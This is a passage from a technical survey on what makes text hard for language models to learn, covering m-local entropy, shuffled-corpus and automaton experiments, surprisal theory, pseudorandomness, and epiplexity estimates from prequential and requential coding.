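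A learner that always used every earlier symbol would need 15 estimates in either order, so the swap would not make learning harder. It would also learn more slowly than the first learner in both cases. The swapped text is harder only for a learner that favors short contexts. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, and this one helps on text like English.

However, m-local entropy can't rank texts by difficulty when their entropies differ. Fair coin tosses have the highest m-local entropy possible for two symbols, yet a model learns them almost immediately. The relevant quantity is the gap between m-local entropy and the entropy per symbol, which is the information that lies beyond the short context. Reversible reorderings of one text all have the same entropy, so m-local entropy ranks them in the same order as the gap.

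### Shuffled newspapers

In their first experiment, Someya and colleagues used about 200,000 sentences (5 million tokens) of newspaper text from 1987–89. They made 123 reordered versions with the same global entropy as the original. Twenty reordered all sentences of the same length in the same way, 100 shuffled tokens only within windows of 3 to 7 tokens, and three reversed each sentence or separated its odd- and even-numbered tokens. They trained small transformers and LSTMs on the original and each reordered version. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

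| Version | 2-local entropy | 3-local entropy | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.67 | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 6.98 | 4.39 | 2.98 |
| Even-numbered tokens first | 7.91 | 5.10 | 3.76 |
| Shuffled in windows of 3 | 8.12 | 5.05 | 3.68 |
| Shuffled in windows of 7 | 8.47 | 5.36 | 4.03 |
| Fixed order for each length | 8.77 | 5.73 | 4.60 |

The networks' average surprisal on held-out text rose with 4-local entropy, which accounted for 92.2% of the variance in surprisal among the LSTMs and 91.5% among the transformers. Results on BabyLM were similar, apart from a slightly different pattern for reversed text.

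This correlation is strong evidence that the networks find it harder to learn texts with disrupted local statistics, but weaker evidence that m-local entropy is the right measure of the disruption. All but four of the versions are shuffles of varying severity, so anything else that grows with severity, such as the average distance a word moves, would probably also correlate closely with surprisal. The types of shuffle also differ in how many separate orders there are to learn.

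The entropy estimates are also less certain than the R² suggests. Nobody knows the true m-local entropy of newspaper text, so Someya and colleagues estimated it with n-gram models, which predict each token from how often short sequences occur. They checked this method on 16 artificial sources for which they could calculate the exact value. With 200,000 strings, the average error was 0.02% for m = 2, 0.13% for m = 3, 1.5% for m = 4 and 7.6% for m = 5. (The text of the paper puts the error below 1% up to m = 4, which disagrees with its table.)

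Those sources had only 32 or 48 symbols, which allow at most 5.3 million sequences of four. A newspaper's vocabulary allows far more, and most of the four-word sequences that occur do so only once. The n-gram models were also trained on the text they scored, so a sequence that occurred once would look nearly certain. The estimates for m = 4 and m = 5 are therefore probably too low, although they may still rank the versions correctly.

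### Random automata

To check that the result did not depend on English or on shuffling, Someya and colleagues repeated the test with probabilistic finite-state automata. At each step, such a machine either stops or follows one of the arrows leaving its current state, according to fixed probabilities. When it follows an arrow, it emits the arrow's symbol and moves to the state the arrow points to. The AB source is almost such an automaton, with one state for "the last symbol was A" and another for "the last symbol was B", but it would also have to count to four to stop at the right point.

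The 225 automata had 16, 24 or 32 states and 32, 48 or 64 symbols, with 25 automata for each combination. An automaton's entropy and m-local entropy can both be calculated exactly from its probabilities, so neither had to be estimated. Each network's score was its excess surprisal per symbol.

In all nine groups, m-local entropy correlated positively with excess surprisal for both kinds of network, though often weakly. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.86 for transformers and from 0.12 to 0.70 for LSTMs. With 25 automata in a group, a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. For 4-local entropy, eight of the nine transformer correlations exceed that level, but only five of the nine LSTM correlations do. The automata in a group also shared five basic layouts, so they provide less evidence than 25 independent automata would.

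Subtracting the entropy corrects the networks' scores but not the predictor, m-local entropy. An automaton can have high m-local entropy because its short contexts are uninformative or because it is very random, and only uninformative contexts should make it harder to learn. Using m-local entropy minus entropy as the predictor would have separated these two causes.

Someya and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and say they have not found the mechanism. They also note that automata, whose memory is limited to their current state, cover only a small part of the possible languages.

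### What else makes an automaton hard to learn?

Earlier work had already tied the difficulty of automata to other properties. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* drew on 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states, and trained 15,000 transformers and 15,000 recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs). The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each property changed the KL divergence when the other properties stayed the same. The table gives the change for an increase of one standard deviation:

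| Property | Recurrent networks (bits per string) | Transformers (bits per string) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Average string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Number of symbols | not significant | +2.10 |
| Entropy | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Size of the network's hidden state | −0.63 | −2.76 |

Each state has its own list of next-symbol probabilities, and the rank is roughly the number of basic patterns needed to build all these lists. The researchers proved that a network can match an automaton exactly only if its hidden state, the numbers it uses to summarize the context, is at least as large as the rank. The theory therefore predicts the effect of rank. The effect of length is harder to interpret because the KL divergence here covers the whole string, so the total error grows with length even if each symbol is equally easy.

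The negative effect of entropy is consistent with the coin-toss example. The researchers suggest that a truly random automaton is trivial to imitate, while one with more hidden structure gives a network more to learn.

Both sets of experiments compare automata that differ in many ways at once, and *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* shows how badly this can mislead. The paper examines how the number of times a symbol occurs in training affects how well a network learns it. In a simple comparison of random automata with 50 states, the KL divergence for a symbol rose with its frequency up to about 250 occurrences, as if more examples made learning harder. This happened because the automata that rarely produced the symbol were easier to learn for other reasons. When the researchers changed the sampling to control the number of occurrences directly, the divergence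 fell as that number grew. The paper does not apply this method to m-local entropy, so the correlation that Someya and colleagues found could be causal or could have a similar hidden cause.

### Testing distance directly

*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* comes closest to a direct test. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues built languages in which nearby symbols provide no information about the next one. They used six letters, a to f, in groups of three. The first letter of each group is random, and a rule determines the other two. One rule might move forward one letter each time, giving "abc", and another might move forward two, wrapping around after f, giving "dfb".

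In the control language, groups that follow the same rule come one after another. In the test language, the researchers interleaved the groups, so that "abc" and "dfb" become "adbfcb". Each letter then depends on letters two places away, and its immediate neighbor doesn't help predict it. Interleaving more groups pushes the related letters further apart, up to nine places in the experiment. Both languages contain the same symbols in a different order, so they have the same entropy, about 0.86 bits per token.

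GPT-2 came within 1% of this minimum on every language, and distance affected only how quickly it reached it. Models trained on interleaved text had much higher loss during the first 5,000 training steps, and the delay generally grew with the distance. In some stretches of training they did no better than random guessing, which never happened with the controls.

This may be consistent with the lasting difference that Someya and colleagues found. Based on the training settings, 5,000 steps correspond to about 80 million tokens, 16 times as much text as the whole newspaper corpus. On a small corpus, a network that needs more examples to find distant relations may run out of useful data, so that slow learning leads to a permanent gap. Slow learning also counts as difficulty if learnability is defined for a given amount of data.

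McInnerney and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. In natural text, short-range relations are far more common than long-range ones, so models get more practice with them. Their artificial languages have relations of only one length, which removes this imbalance. But these languages are extremely simple, and interleaving both lengthens relations and makes them cross.

DeBERTa, a model that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides, learned the interleaved languages about as quickly as the controls. This suggests that the preference for nearby information may come from predicting text from left to right. The evidence is tentative because DeBERTa also differs in how it represents the positions of tokens.

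### Rare patterns and hierarchy

In real text, it is hard to separate the effect of a pattern's rarity from the effect of the distance between its parts. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) defines a token's difficulty as the point in training when the main drop in its loss occurs. According to the paper, larger patterns come in many more varieties, and each one recurs less often, so a model learns it later. A pattern that spans ten words could therefore be hard to learn because it is rare rather than because its parts are far apart.

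The frequency of single words can't explain the shuffling results, since shuffling leaves it unchanged. It does affect surprisal. When *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaced words in test sentences with rarer ones, the average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 between the most and least common groups. Even a perfect model gives a rare word higher surprisal, so this drop isn't evidence that rare words are harder to learn. Rare combinations of words remain a plausible cause of the shuffling penalty, because a shuffle separates words that usually occur together and so replaces a few frequent short sequences with many infrequent ones.

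Hierarchy, the nesting of phrases within phrases, may also make a text harder to learn. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) shows that a model's KL divergence from a nested grammar breaks down into contributions from the grammar's smaller parts. If a rule contains itself R times on average, the total divergence grows without limit as R approaches 1. At R = 0.9, one use of the rule leads to 10 uses on average, counting the first, and each adds its own errors. But the strings also grow longer, so this result does not establish that nesting raises the excess surprisal per symbol.

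Hierarchy and local predictability may also work together. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) argues that networks can discover nested structure from correlations between nearby symbols. It cites earlier work in which learning became virtually impossible when researchers chose the grammar's rules to remove the useful correlations. On this view, a network needs local clues to find the hierarchy. Hunter's proposed comparison would address whether networks prefer hierarchical rules over counting rules in English when distance is held equal.

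### The link to human reading

The idea of local predictability comes from research on people. Under surprisal theory, which grew out of the work of Hale and Levy, the effort of reading a word w in context c is proportional to its surprisal:

difficulty(w | c) ∝ −log p(w | c)

Researchers compare surprisal with measures of difficulty such as reading time. Garden-path sentences are a demanding test, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which the last word forces readers to revise their interpretation. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers estimate from ordinary sentences how much reading time increases with surprisal, then use this to predict the delay at the word that resolves the ambiguity. The delay predicted from language models' surprisal is typically too short.

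Surprisal theory in this form assumes that a reader remembers the whole context. In 2020 Futrell, Gibson and Levy proposed *lossy-context surprisal*, in which the reader predicts each word from an imperfect memory of the earlier ones. If that memory holds only the last m − 1 words, the average difficulty of a text is its m-local entropy. Someya and colleagues took m-local entropy from this theory and applied it to learning.

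How much support does this give to the idea that models and people share a bias? Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that surprisal theory by itself predicts nothing, because it doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. For any pattern of reading difficulty, someone can construct a language model that fits it perfectly:

q(w | c) = e^(−difficulty(w | c)) / Z(c)

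Z(c) is the sum of the numerators over all possible next words, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only three words can come next, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and surprisals of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 nats. Each surprisal is the difficulty minus 0.59, so the fit is perfect, and it would also be perfect if the difficulties were in the opposite order.

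The construction requires that the difficulty of ending a sentence not grow too quickly with its length. Otherwise, the model might give some probability to sentences that never end. The construction also relies on a baseline (the 0.59) that can differ between contexts. Some patterns would be impossible if difficulty had to be strictly proportional to surprisal, with no baseline. But researchers allow for a baseline when they analyze reading times, so the objection applies to the theory as they use it.

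Cotterell holds that tests of surprisal theory rely on an unstated assumption that the right probabilities are those of the source that produced the text. If that assumption is correct, better language models should predict reading times better. Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that they do only up to a certain size, and that larger models beyond it predict reading times worse. Later work found the same pattern in four families of models and in brain imaging. Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause, since others report that the middle layers of large models still match reading times well.

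Cotterell's remedy is to choose the model on independent grounds, such as separate evidence about human memory. Lossy-context surprisal partly meets this requirement if its account of forgetting comes from such evidence, but its probabilities still come from a model like GPT-2, which nobody chose for its resemblance to a reader. One objection is that scientists never test a theory in isolation. Newton's second law, too, yields no predictions until someone specifies the forces. Cotterell replies that physicists fix the laws of force in advance and apply them to new phenomena, whereas some researchers now fit language models to the same reading times they want to explain.

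Cotterell rules out treating a good fit as an explanation when the model was free to vary. Some results about surprisal and reading are still informative, because the claim that a particular model's surprisal predicts reading times can fail, and it does fail for garden-path sentences.

Models with similar scores may reach them differently. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three language models with the words people chose to complete about 3,000 sentences. The final predictions of two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92, but the probabilities of likely words developed quite differently from layer to layer. The two models therefore make nearly the same predictions about behavior but imply different explanations of it.

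### Why ease for a model doesn't establish ease for people

Surprisal theory is about fluent readers, so even a perfect match between surprisal and reading times would not show that the same languages are learnable for models and children.

People and models may also learn similarly for different reasons. People forget earlier words, so they have a reason to favor nearby ones. A transformer has direct access to every token in its context, so its preference must have another cause, perhaps the amount of data that long contexts require. Someya and colleagues suggest that people and models may share the bias because both process language in order, and the result with DeBERTa gives this some support. Kallini and Potts conclude more modestly that very general learning mechanisms are enough to produce some of the locality effects found in language.

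Reversed English is the clearest case where people and language models could differ in what they can learn. It has nearly the same m-local entropy as ordinary English, so if local predictability were all that mattered to people, children should be able to learn it. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) and Bowers and Mitchell both argue that people learn differently from models, and Bowers and Mitchell add that models need orders of magnitude more language than a child hears. If they are right, m-local entropy captures at most part of what makes a language learnable for people. Teaching people small artificial languages with equal entropy but different m-local entropy could settle the question, which training more networks can't do.

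## How do limits on computation change what surprisal measures?

A text can also be hard to learn because working out the next symbol takes more computation than a model can do. Entropy doesn't account for this, since it is the average surprisal of a perfect predictor with unlimited time. In an extreme case from cryptography, the entropy is tiny, yet every practical model has about the same surprisal as it would on coin tosses.

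### Pseudorandom text

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Some generators do this by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The seed determines the whole output, so if the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, or about 0.00026 bits per symbol.

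A predictor with unlimited time could come close to this. It would run the generator on all 2^256 seeds and discard every seed whose output didn't match the symbols so far. After a few hundred symbols, almost certainly only the right seed would remain, and it would determine every later symbol. No real computer could finish the search. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no program that runs in polynomial time (growing no faster than some fixed power of the length) can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. On the output of such a generator, a practical model averages about 1 bit per symbol at best, nearly 4,000 times the entropy.

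Secure generators exist only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to undo. Modern cryptography assumes that there are.

A good model's excess surprisal is therefore zero on coin tosses and almost 1 bit per symbol on the generator's output, even though no efficient test can distinguish them. If learnability means a small gap between model and source, the coin tosses are among the easiest texts to learn and the generator's output is among the hardest.

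In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) proved that any efficient model that scores at least as well as the coin-toss model on the generator's output must be almost identical to it. The proof assumes that the model never gives an outcome an extremely small probability, which the final step of a neural network normally ensures. Fortnow sees this result as a source of machine learning's power, because a model can treat anything it can't compute as if it were random.

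Encryption has the same effect on a real corpus. Suppose every sentence is encrypted with one fixed key. The transformation is reversible, has a short description and leaves the entropy unchanged, but a model trained on the encrypted text would learn little beyond recognizing exact repeats.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed measuring information relative to a limited family of predictors, called V. The uncertainty about Y is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the family can reach. The V-information that Z provides about Y is how far this uncertainty falls when the predictors can also use Z. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a family of only linear predictors. If Z encodes Y in a highly nonlinear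 way, it may contain a lot of Shannon information about Y but little that these predictors can use.

V-information depends on which variable is used to predict the other, and computation can create it. Two primes make their product easy to predict, but if they are large enough, recovering them from the product takes an enormous amount of computation, even though the product determines them. A program that factors the product and prints the primes adds no Shannon information, but it gives a fast predictor information that the predictor could not have obtained itself.

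Finzi and colleagues have two main objections to this approach. It limits the time a predictor may take to run but not the time someone may spend finding it. It also measures only what stays unpredictable, which says nothing about how much the predictor had to learn. Their alternative adds a time limit to the two-part code. Among all programs that can compute the probability of a dataset X, and generate samples like it, within time T, they choose the program P that minimizes

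|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T. The average surprisal of the data under that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T.

| Data (n bits) | Entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple repeating pattern | about 0 | about 0 | small |
| Coin tosses | n | about n | small |
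| Secure generator with a k-bit seed | at most k | about n | small |

Time-bounded entropy is never below entropy, but it can be slightly higher than the lowest surprisal possible within the time limit. A longer program might predict slightly better, but the definition excludes it unless it reduces surprisal by more bits than it adds to the program's length.

The bottom row of the table is a theorem of Finzi and colleagues. An efficient compression program can shorten at most a fraction 2^−t of all strings by t bits or more, because the probabilities it assigns can't add up to more than 1. If the generator's output fell among those strings noticeably more often than that, checking the compressed length would be an efficient way to tell the output from coin tosses, which is impossible if the generator is secure. Adding up the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on limits the average saving to about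 1 bit, plus a negligible term, so the time-bounded entropy is almost n. A program that treats all strings as equally likely keeps the sum of entropy and epiplexity to at most n plus a constant, which leaves almost nothing for epiplexity.

By contrast, each of these strings has low Kolmogorov complexity, even with a time limit, because a short, fast program can contain the seed and print the string. A probabilistic model of the source has to cover all the seeds, and it is hard to find out which one produced a given string.

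Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, assuming one-way functions exist. That bound is very small for a dataset of billions of tokens, so the case that real data have a lot of epiplexity depends on experiments.

### Does a cheap reversal keep shuffled text easy to predict?

Finzi and colleagues also limit how much a reversible rewriting g can raise the total, S_T + H_T, which they call MDL_T:

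MDL_T′(g(X)) ≤ MDL_T(X) + |g⁻¹| + constant

Here g⁻¹ is the program that undoes the rewriting, and T′ is T plus the time that program takes. To score a rewritten text, a program can restore the original and score that. The program must also generate rewritten samples, so the rewriting itself has to be fast, which it is for a shuffle. The fixed orders that Mayer Martins and colleagues used take up to 13,800 bits to list and almost no time to undo. Shuffling therefore adds at most about 13,800 bits to the total for their whole corpus.

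The bound can hold even if no one can find the short program. The corpus encrypted with a fixed key also satisfies it, because a program with the key built in can decrypt the text and score it. Finzi and colleagues make a similar objection to V-information. Their own formal definition limits only the running time of the chosen program, although their practical estimates include the computation used in training.

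The bound also doesn't cover next-token prediction. The program it describes needs the complete text before it can undo the shuffle, whereas a language model must assign a probability to the first shuffled word without knowing the rest. To calculate that probability from the probabilities of whole sentences, the model would have to sum over every possible completion, of which there are about 10^80 for a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 16,000.

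A left-to-right model of the original text doesn't make the sum easy to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) considers the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". Under an ordinary language model, this is a sum over all texts of that length with that ending, and computing it exactly is intractable in general. If a shuffle moves the last word to the front, predicting the first word of the shuffled text requires the same kind of sum. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) also notes that predicting the next token can be efficient even when exact calculations over complete sequences are hard.

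One-way functions show that reordering a string can make it hard to predict even when the reordering is trivial to undo. Let f be a one-way function that maps each string of n bits to a different string of n bits. A source picks a random x and emits x followed by f(x). The first half has a surprisal of n bits and the second half has a surprisal of zero, because a model can compute f(x) from x. If the source emits f(x) first instead, scoring a complete string is still easy, since a program only has to check that the two halves match. But a next-token predictor would have to invert f to predict x from f(x), which is hard because f is one-way.

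Fortnow gives the same example of a distribution that an efficient program can sample but an efficient next-token predictor cannot match. Finzi and colleagues prove that the two conditional predictions take more bits in total in the hard order, by a margin that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. This is a weak lower bound, and the real gap could be much larger. Lin, Jaech and colleagues conclude more generally, in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021), that standard language models, which do only polynomial computation per symbol, can't represent sources whose next-symbol probabilities are harder to compute than that.

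Shuffled English may or may not be such a case. If each word depended only on the one before it, a program could work through the missing words one position at a time without listing the completions. English has longer dependencies, but a network might learn good approximations. The shuffling penalty may therefore reflect limits on computation as well as the difficulty of learning the orders from limited data, and experiments that only hold entropy fixed can't separate the two.

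### Predicting forward and backward

Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of direction with an elementary cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbors. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbor's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbor was 1. Running the rule forward is easy, but researchers believe recovering an earlier row from a later one is hard.

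When transformers were trained to predict the row that Rule 30 produces after eight steps from the starting row, their average surprisal fell to the entropy. When they were trained to predict the starting row from the later one, it stayed above the entropy. Cryptographers don't rely on Rule 30, and nobody has proved that it is one-way, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't confirm it.

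A much weaker asymmetry appears in ordinary language. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models with 405 million parameters on about 27 billion tokens of web text, once to predict the next token and once to predict the previous one:

| Language | Forward loss (nats) | Backward loss (nats) | Difference (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 0.03 |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 0.11 |

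Models consistently predicted text more easily forward than backward, across eight languages and more than 50 combinations of model type, size and context length. The gap grew as the context lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens, and it was much smaller in the smallest models. This fits the earlier finding that reversing single sentences barely affects small models. Reversing text barely changes its local predictability, so local predictability can't easily explain the gap.

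People also seem to find the backward direction harder. Papadopoulos and colleagues recount that in 1951 Shannon had people guess the next or the previous letter. Guessing backward felt much harder to the participants, but their scores were only slightly worse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues use multiplication to explain how such a gap could arise. If the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9 are equally likely and written like "3 × 4 = 12", then from left to right each factor has a surprisal of 3.17 bits and the product has none. From right to left, the surprisals in this example are 2.76 bits for the 2, 1.58 for the 1, 2 for the 4 and 0 for the 3. The total is 6.34 bits in both directions, and a model can easily memorize the whole table. If the factors are very large primes instead, predicting from left to right still requires only multiplication, but predicting from right to left requires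 factoring.

It is less clear whether language contains many such relations. Computation and data are also hard to separate here, because the backward model might need more examples but no more computation per token.

### How much has a model learned?

If surprisal mixes true randomness with what a model can't compute, it would be useful to measure separately how much structure the model has absorbed. Epiplexity is meant to measure this, but its definition requires searching all programs, which is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues search over neural networks instead. Describing a network by listing its weights would take far too many bits, most of which record nothing the network learned. Finzi and colleagues therefore describe the training process instead, in either of two ways.

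*Prequential coding* trains the model while compressing, as nncp does. It compresses each batch of training data with the current model, then trains the model on that batch. Since a decompressor can repeat the training, the compressed data also determine the final model. Their total length is the area under the loss curve. To isolate the part that belongs to the model, Finzi and colleagues subtract the length that the same data would have under the final model. A made-up run with four batches shows the calculation:

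| Batch | Surprisal before training on it (bits) | Surprisal under the final model (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 550 | 350 |
| 2 | 700 | 550 | 150 |
| 3 | 600 | 550 | 50 |
| 4 | 550 | 550 | 0 |
| Total | 2,750 | 2,200 | 550 |

The area between the loss curve and its final level is 550 bits, which is the estimated epiplexity. The area is zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

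Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. Both totals are upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper bounds is not necessarily a bound itself. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take too long to run. A badly chosen learning rate can also inflate the area by slowing learning, so Finzi and colleagues look for the settings that give the shortest total code.

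*Requential coding* avoids these problems by describing a model that learns from its own output. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the procedure, which uses two models, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher trains on real data. The student starts from weights that anyone can reproduce.
2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using random numbers that the decompressor can also reproduce.
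3. The encoder accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's probabilities.
4. The encoder records the number of the accepted candidate, and the student trains on that batch.
5. The teacher moves on, and the process repeats from step 2.

The decompressor can rebuild the student from the recorded numbers alone. Each number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from the teacher to the student at that step, so the student's description length is roughly the sum of these divergences over training.

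Shannon's four-letter source shows why this takes few bits. Suppose the teacher knows the true probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8) and the student still treats all four letters as equally likely. Under the simplest rule, the teacher accepts every A the student proposes, half of the Bs and a quarter of the Cs and Ds, so the accepted letters follow the teacher's probabilities. Sending one particular letter from the source takes 1.75 bits on average. Sending *some* letter with the right probabilities takes only about 0.25 bits with the best methods, if the letters go in large batches so that the overhead is negligible. Once teacher and student agree, further letters take almost no bits, because the description no longer includes the randomness of the data.

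This method also has weaknesses, which Qiu and colleagues list. It describes the student exactly, but not the teacher. It counts everything the student learned, including what the student later forgot. It requires a second training run alongside the first. Encoding a model can also take exponentially long, so in practice they calculate the length of the code without producing it. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the estimate from this method. The two estimates mostly ranked similar datasets in the same order, although this isn't guaranteed.

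### Three automaton rules

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to check that the measures separate randomness from structure. They trained transformers to take a starting state and predict the state of 64 cells 48 steps later, under three rules. The starting state determines the result, so the result's entropy given that state is zero under all three rules, and any surprisal is in excess of the entropy.

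| Rule | Behavior | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The pattern moves sideways and flips at each step | Falls quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Doesn't fall | Maximal | None measured |
| 54 | Complex patterns that move and collide | Falls slowly | Medium | High |

A model has lower surprisal on rule 15 than on rule 54, but it learns less from rule 15 because there is so little to learn. On rule 30, its surprisal is high and it learns nothing. Ranking the rules by surprisal alone would therefore put rule 54 in the middle, even though the model learns the most from it.

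The estimates for rule 30 also differ from the values the definition would give. A short program can apply the rule 48 times to 64 cells in 3,072 cell updates, so with any realistic time limit, the definition would give all three rules a time-bounded entropy and an epiplexity close to zero. The estimates for rule 30 differ because the transformers had to produce the final state directly and did not learn this program. Finzi and colleagues expect that using a single architecture usually adds only small errors, but for rule 30 it changes the estimates completely.

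Something similar happened with rule 54, where one model predicted the final state directly and another could write out the intermediate states one after another. With little computation, the second model did worse. Above a certain budget it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to run the rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Below that budget, the direct model had to learn the many shapes that rule 54 produces and how they collide. A learner with less computation can thus need a longer program than one with more.

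### When higher surprisal goes with more learning

A model may have to learn things that the source of its training data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about the point in a murder mystery where the text reveals the criminal. To predict the name, a model has to work out who did it, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and never had to work it out.

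A simple version of this used four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually settled at its minimum of h bits. Reaching that minimum took exponentially more computation as h grew, as if the model were testing all 2^h possibilities. Final surprisal and estimated epiplexity, the amount learned, rose together, although the program that generated the data remained very simple.

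In a chess experiment that comes closer to real data, they trained transformers on records of online games in two formats. One lists the moves and then the final board position, and the other puts the final position first. The moves determine the final position, so a model given the moves first can compute it by following the game. A model given the position first must instead predict moves that lead to it.

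Moving the board to the front is reversible, so the two versions have the same entropy. The board-first version still gave a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity, but both differences disappeared when the models had little computation. Finzi and colleagues then trained the models further on two new tasks. Both groups of models did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first models were clearly more accurate at judging how far ahead one side was.

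The accuracy on the second task suggests that the moves-first model had learned less that was useful elsewhere than the other model, even though it had the smaller gap between surprisal and entropy and so matched its own source more closely. If lower surprisal meant more captured structure, the moves-first model should have learned more about chess. This evidence doesn't depend on the epiplexity estimates, but it comes from one of only two tasks, and a harder order could just as well teach a model something useless.

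Models can also differ in surprisal but perform about equally well on a task. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on neuroscience papers, with the text running either forward or backward. The backward models had higher perplexity at every size, but they did about as well on BrainBench, which tests whether a model can pick out the genuine version of a neuroscience abstract.

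Final surprisal does not measure how much a model learned during training. It is the height at which the loss curve ends, while epiplexity is estimated from the area under the curve and above that height. Two curves can end at the same height and enclose very different areas, even with a single dataset. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models reached a given loss with a shorter requential code, although they had up to a hundred times as many parameters.

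### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues applied requential coding to web text, chess games and small images, with models of up to 160 million parameters and the same limit on computation. (The paper gives the size of each dataset as 5 billion tokens in one place and 1 billion in another.) Epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information in all three. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random detail such as exact pixel values.

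Qiu and colleagues later compared 5 billion tokens each of text, images, random strings and simple repeating strings. The requential code was longest for text, shorter for images and very short for both kinds of artificial string. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text prepares models for so many other tasks. But the ranking may depend on how the data are split into tokens. When Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity for much larger datasets from published scaling laws, a different way of tokenizing images raised their epiplexity significantly.

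Those scaling laws also show what the estimate counts as randomness. Suppose the loss after training on D tokens, with a large enough model, is E + B/D^β. For a dataset of D tokens and unlimited computation, Finzi and colleagues derive

epiplexity = β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

and a time-bounded entropy of

D × E + B × D^(1−β)

The second term in the time-bounded entropy is excess surprisal that the model would lose with more data. With β = 0.28, a published value for language, epiplexity is 0.39 times that term, so for every bit of structure the model has learned, about 2.6 bits of learnable structure still count as random.

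The formula also assigns higher epiplexity to data on which the loss falls more slowly. Pandey's least compressible grammars had the smallest β, so a large dataset generated from them would tend to have high epiplexity even though models learned these grammars slowly. Epiplexity therefore doesn't measure how easy a text is to learn, and it can be high because the text is hard to learn.

### Follow-ups in 2026

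Finzi and colleagues propose choosing training data by its epiplexity, reasoning that structure learned from one dataset can be reused on tasks that nobody anticipated. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the general hypothesis "largely untested" and set out to test it. Two of them also worked on the paper by Finzi and colleagues.

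A separate model with 124 million parameters was trained on each of five collections, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. Models trained on collections with higher epiplexity scored better on seven other tasks, with a correlation of 0.88. The total size of the models' weights was almost uncorrelated with the scores. The correlation with epiplexity is based on only five data points and is only marginally significant (p = 0.05). The collections also differ in subject matter, so those with high epiplexity might simply resemble the tasks more closely.

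Another difficulty is that the original estimates work only on data a model has already processed, which makes them useless for deciding what to train on next. Su and colleagues respond with a method called EpiSelect. It fits a scaling law to each collection's loss during training, predicts which collection would add the most epiplexity, and draws more of the next batch from it. They compared it with random sampling and with ADO, an earlier method that favors collections whose loss is falling quickly:

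| Model size | Random sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

These accuracies are averaged over ten tasks and three runs. The advantage over ADO is within the variation between runs for the small model and half a percentage point for the large one. This is modest support for choosing data by epiplexity, and ADO is a demanding comparison because it also tends to pick data with high epiplexity.

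*Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds the practical objection that a network could optimize epiplexity directly only with a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch, which neither prequential nor requential coding provides. EpiSelect avoids this problem by adjusting only the data mixture.

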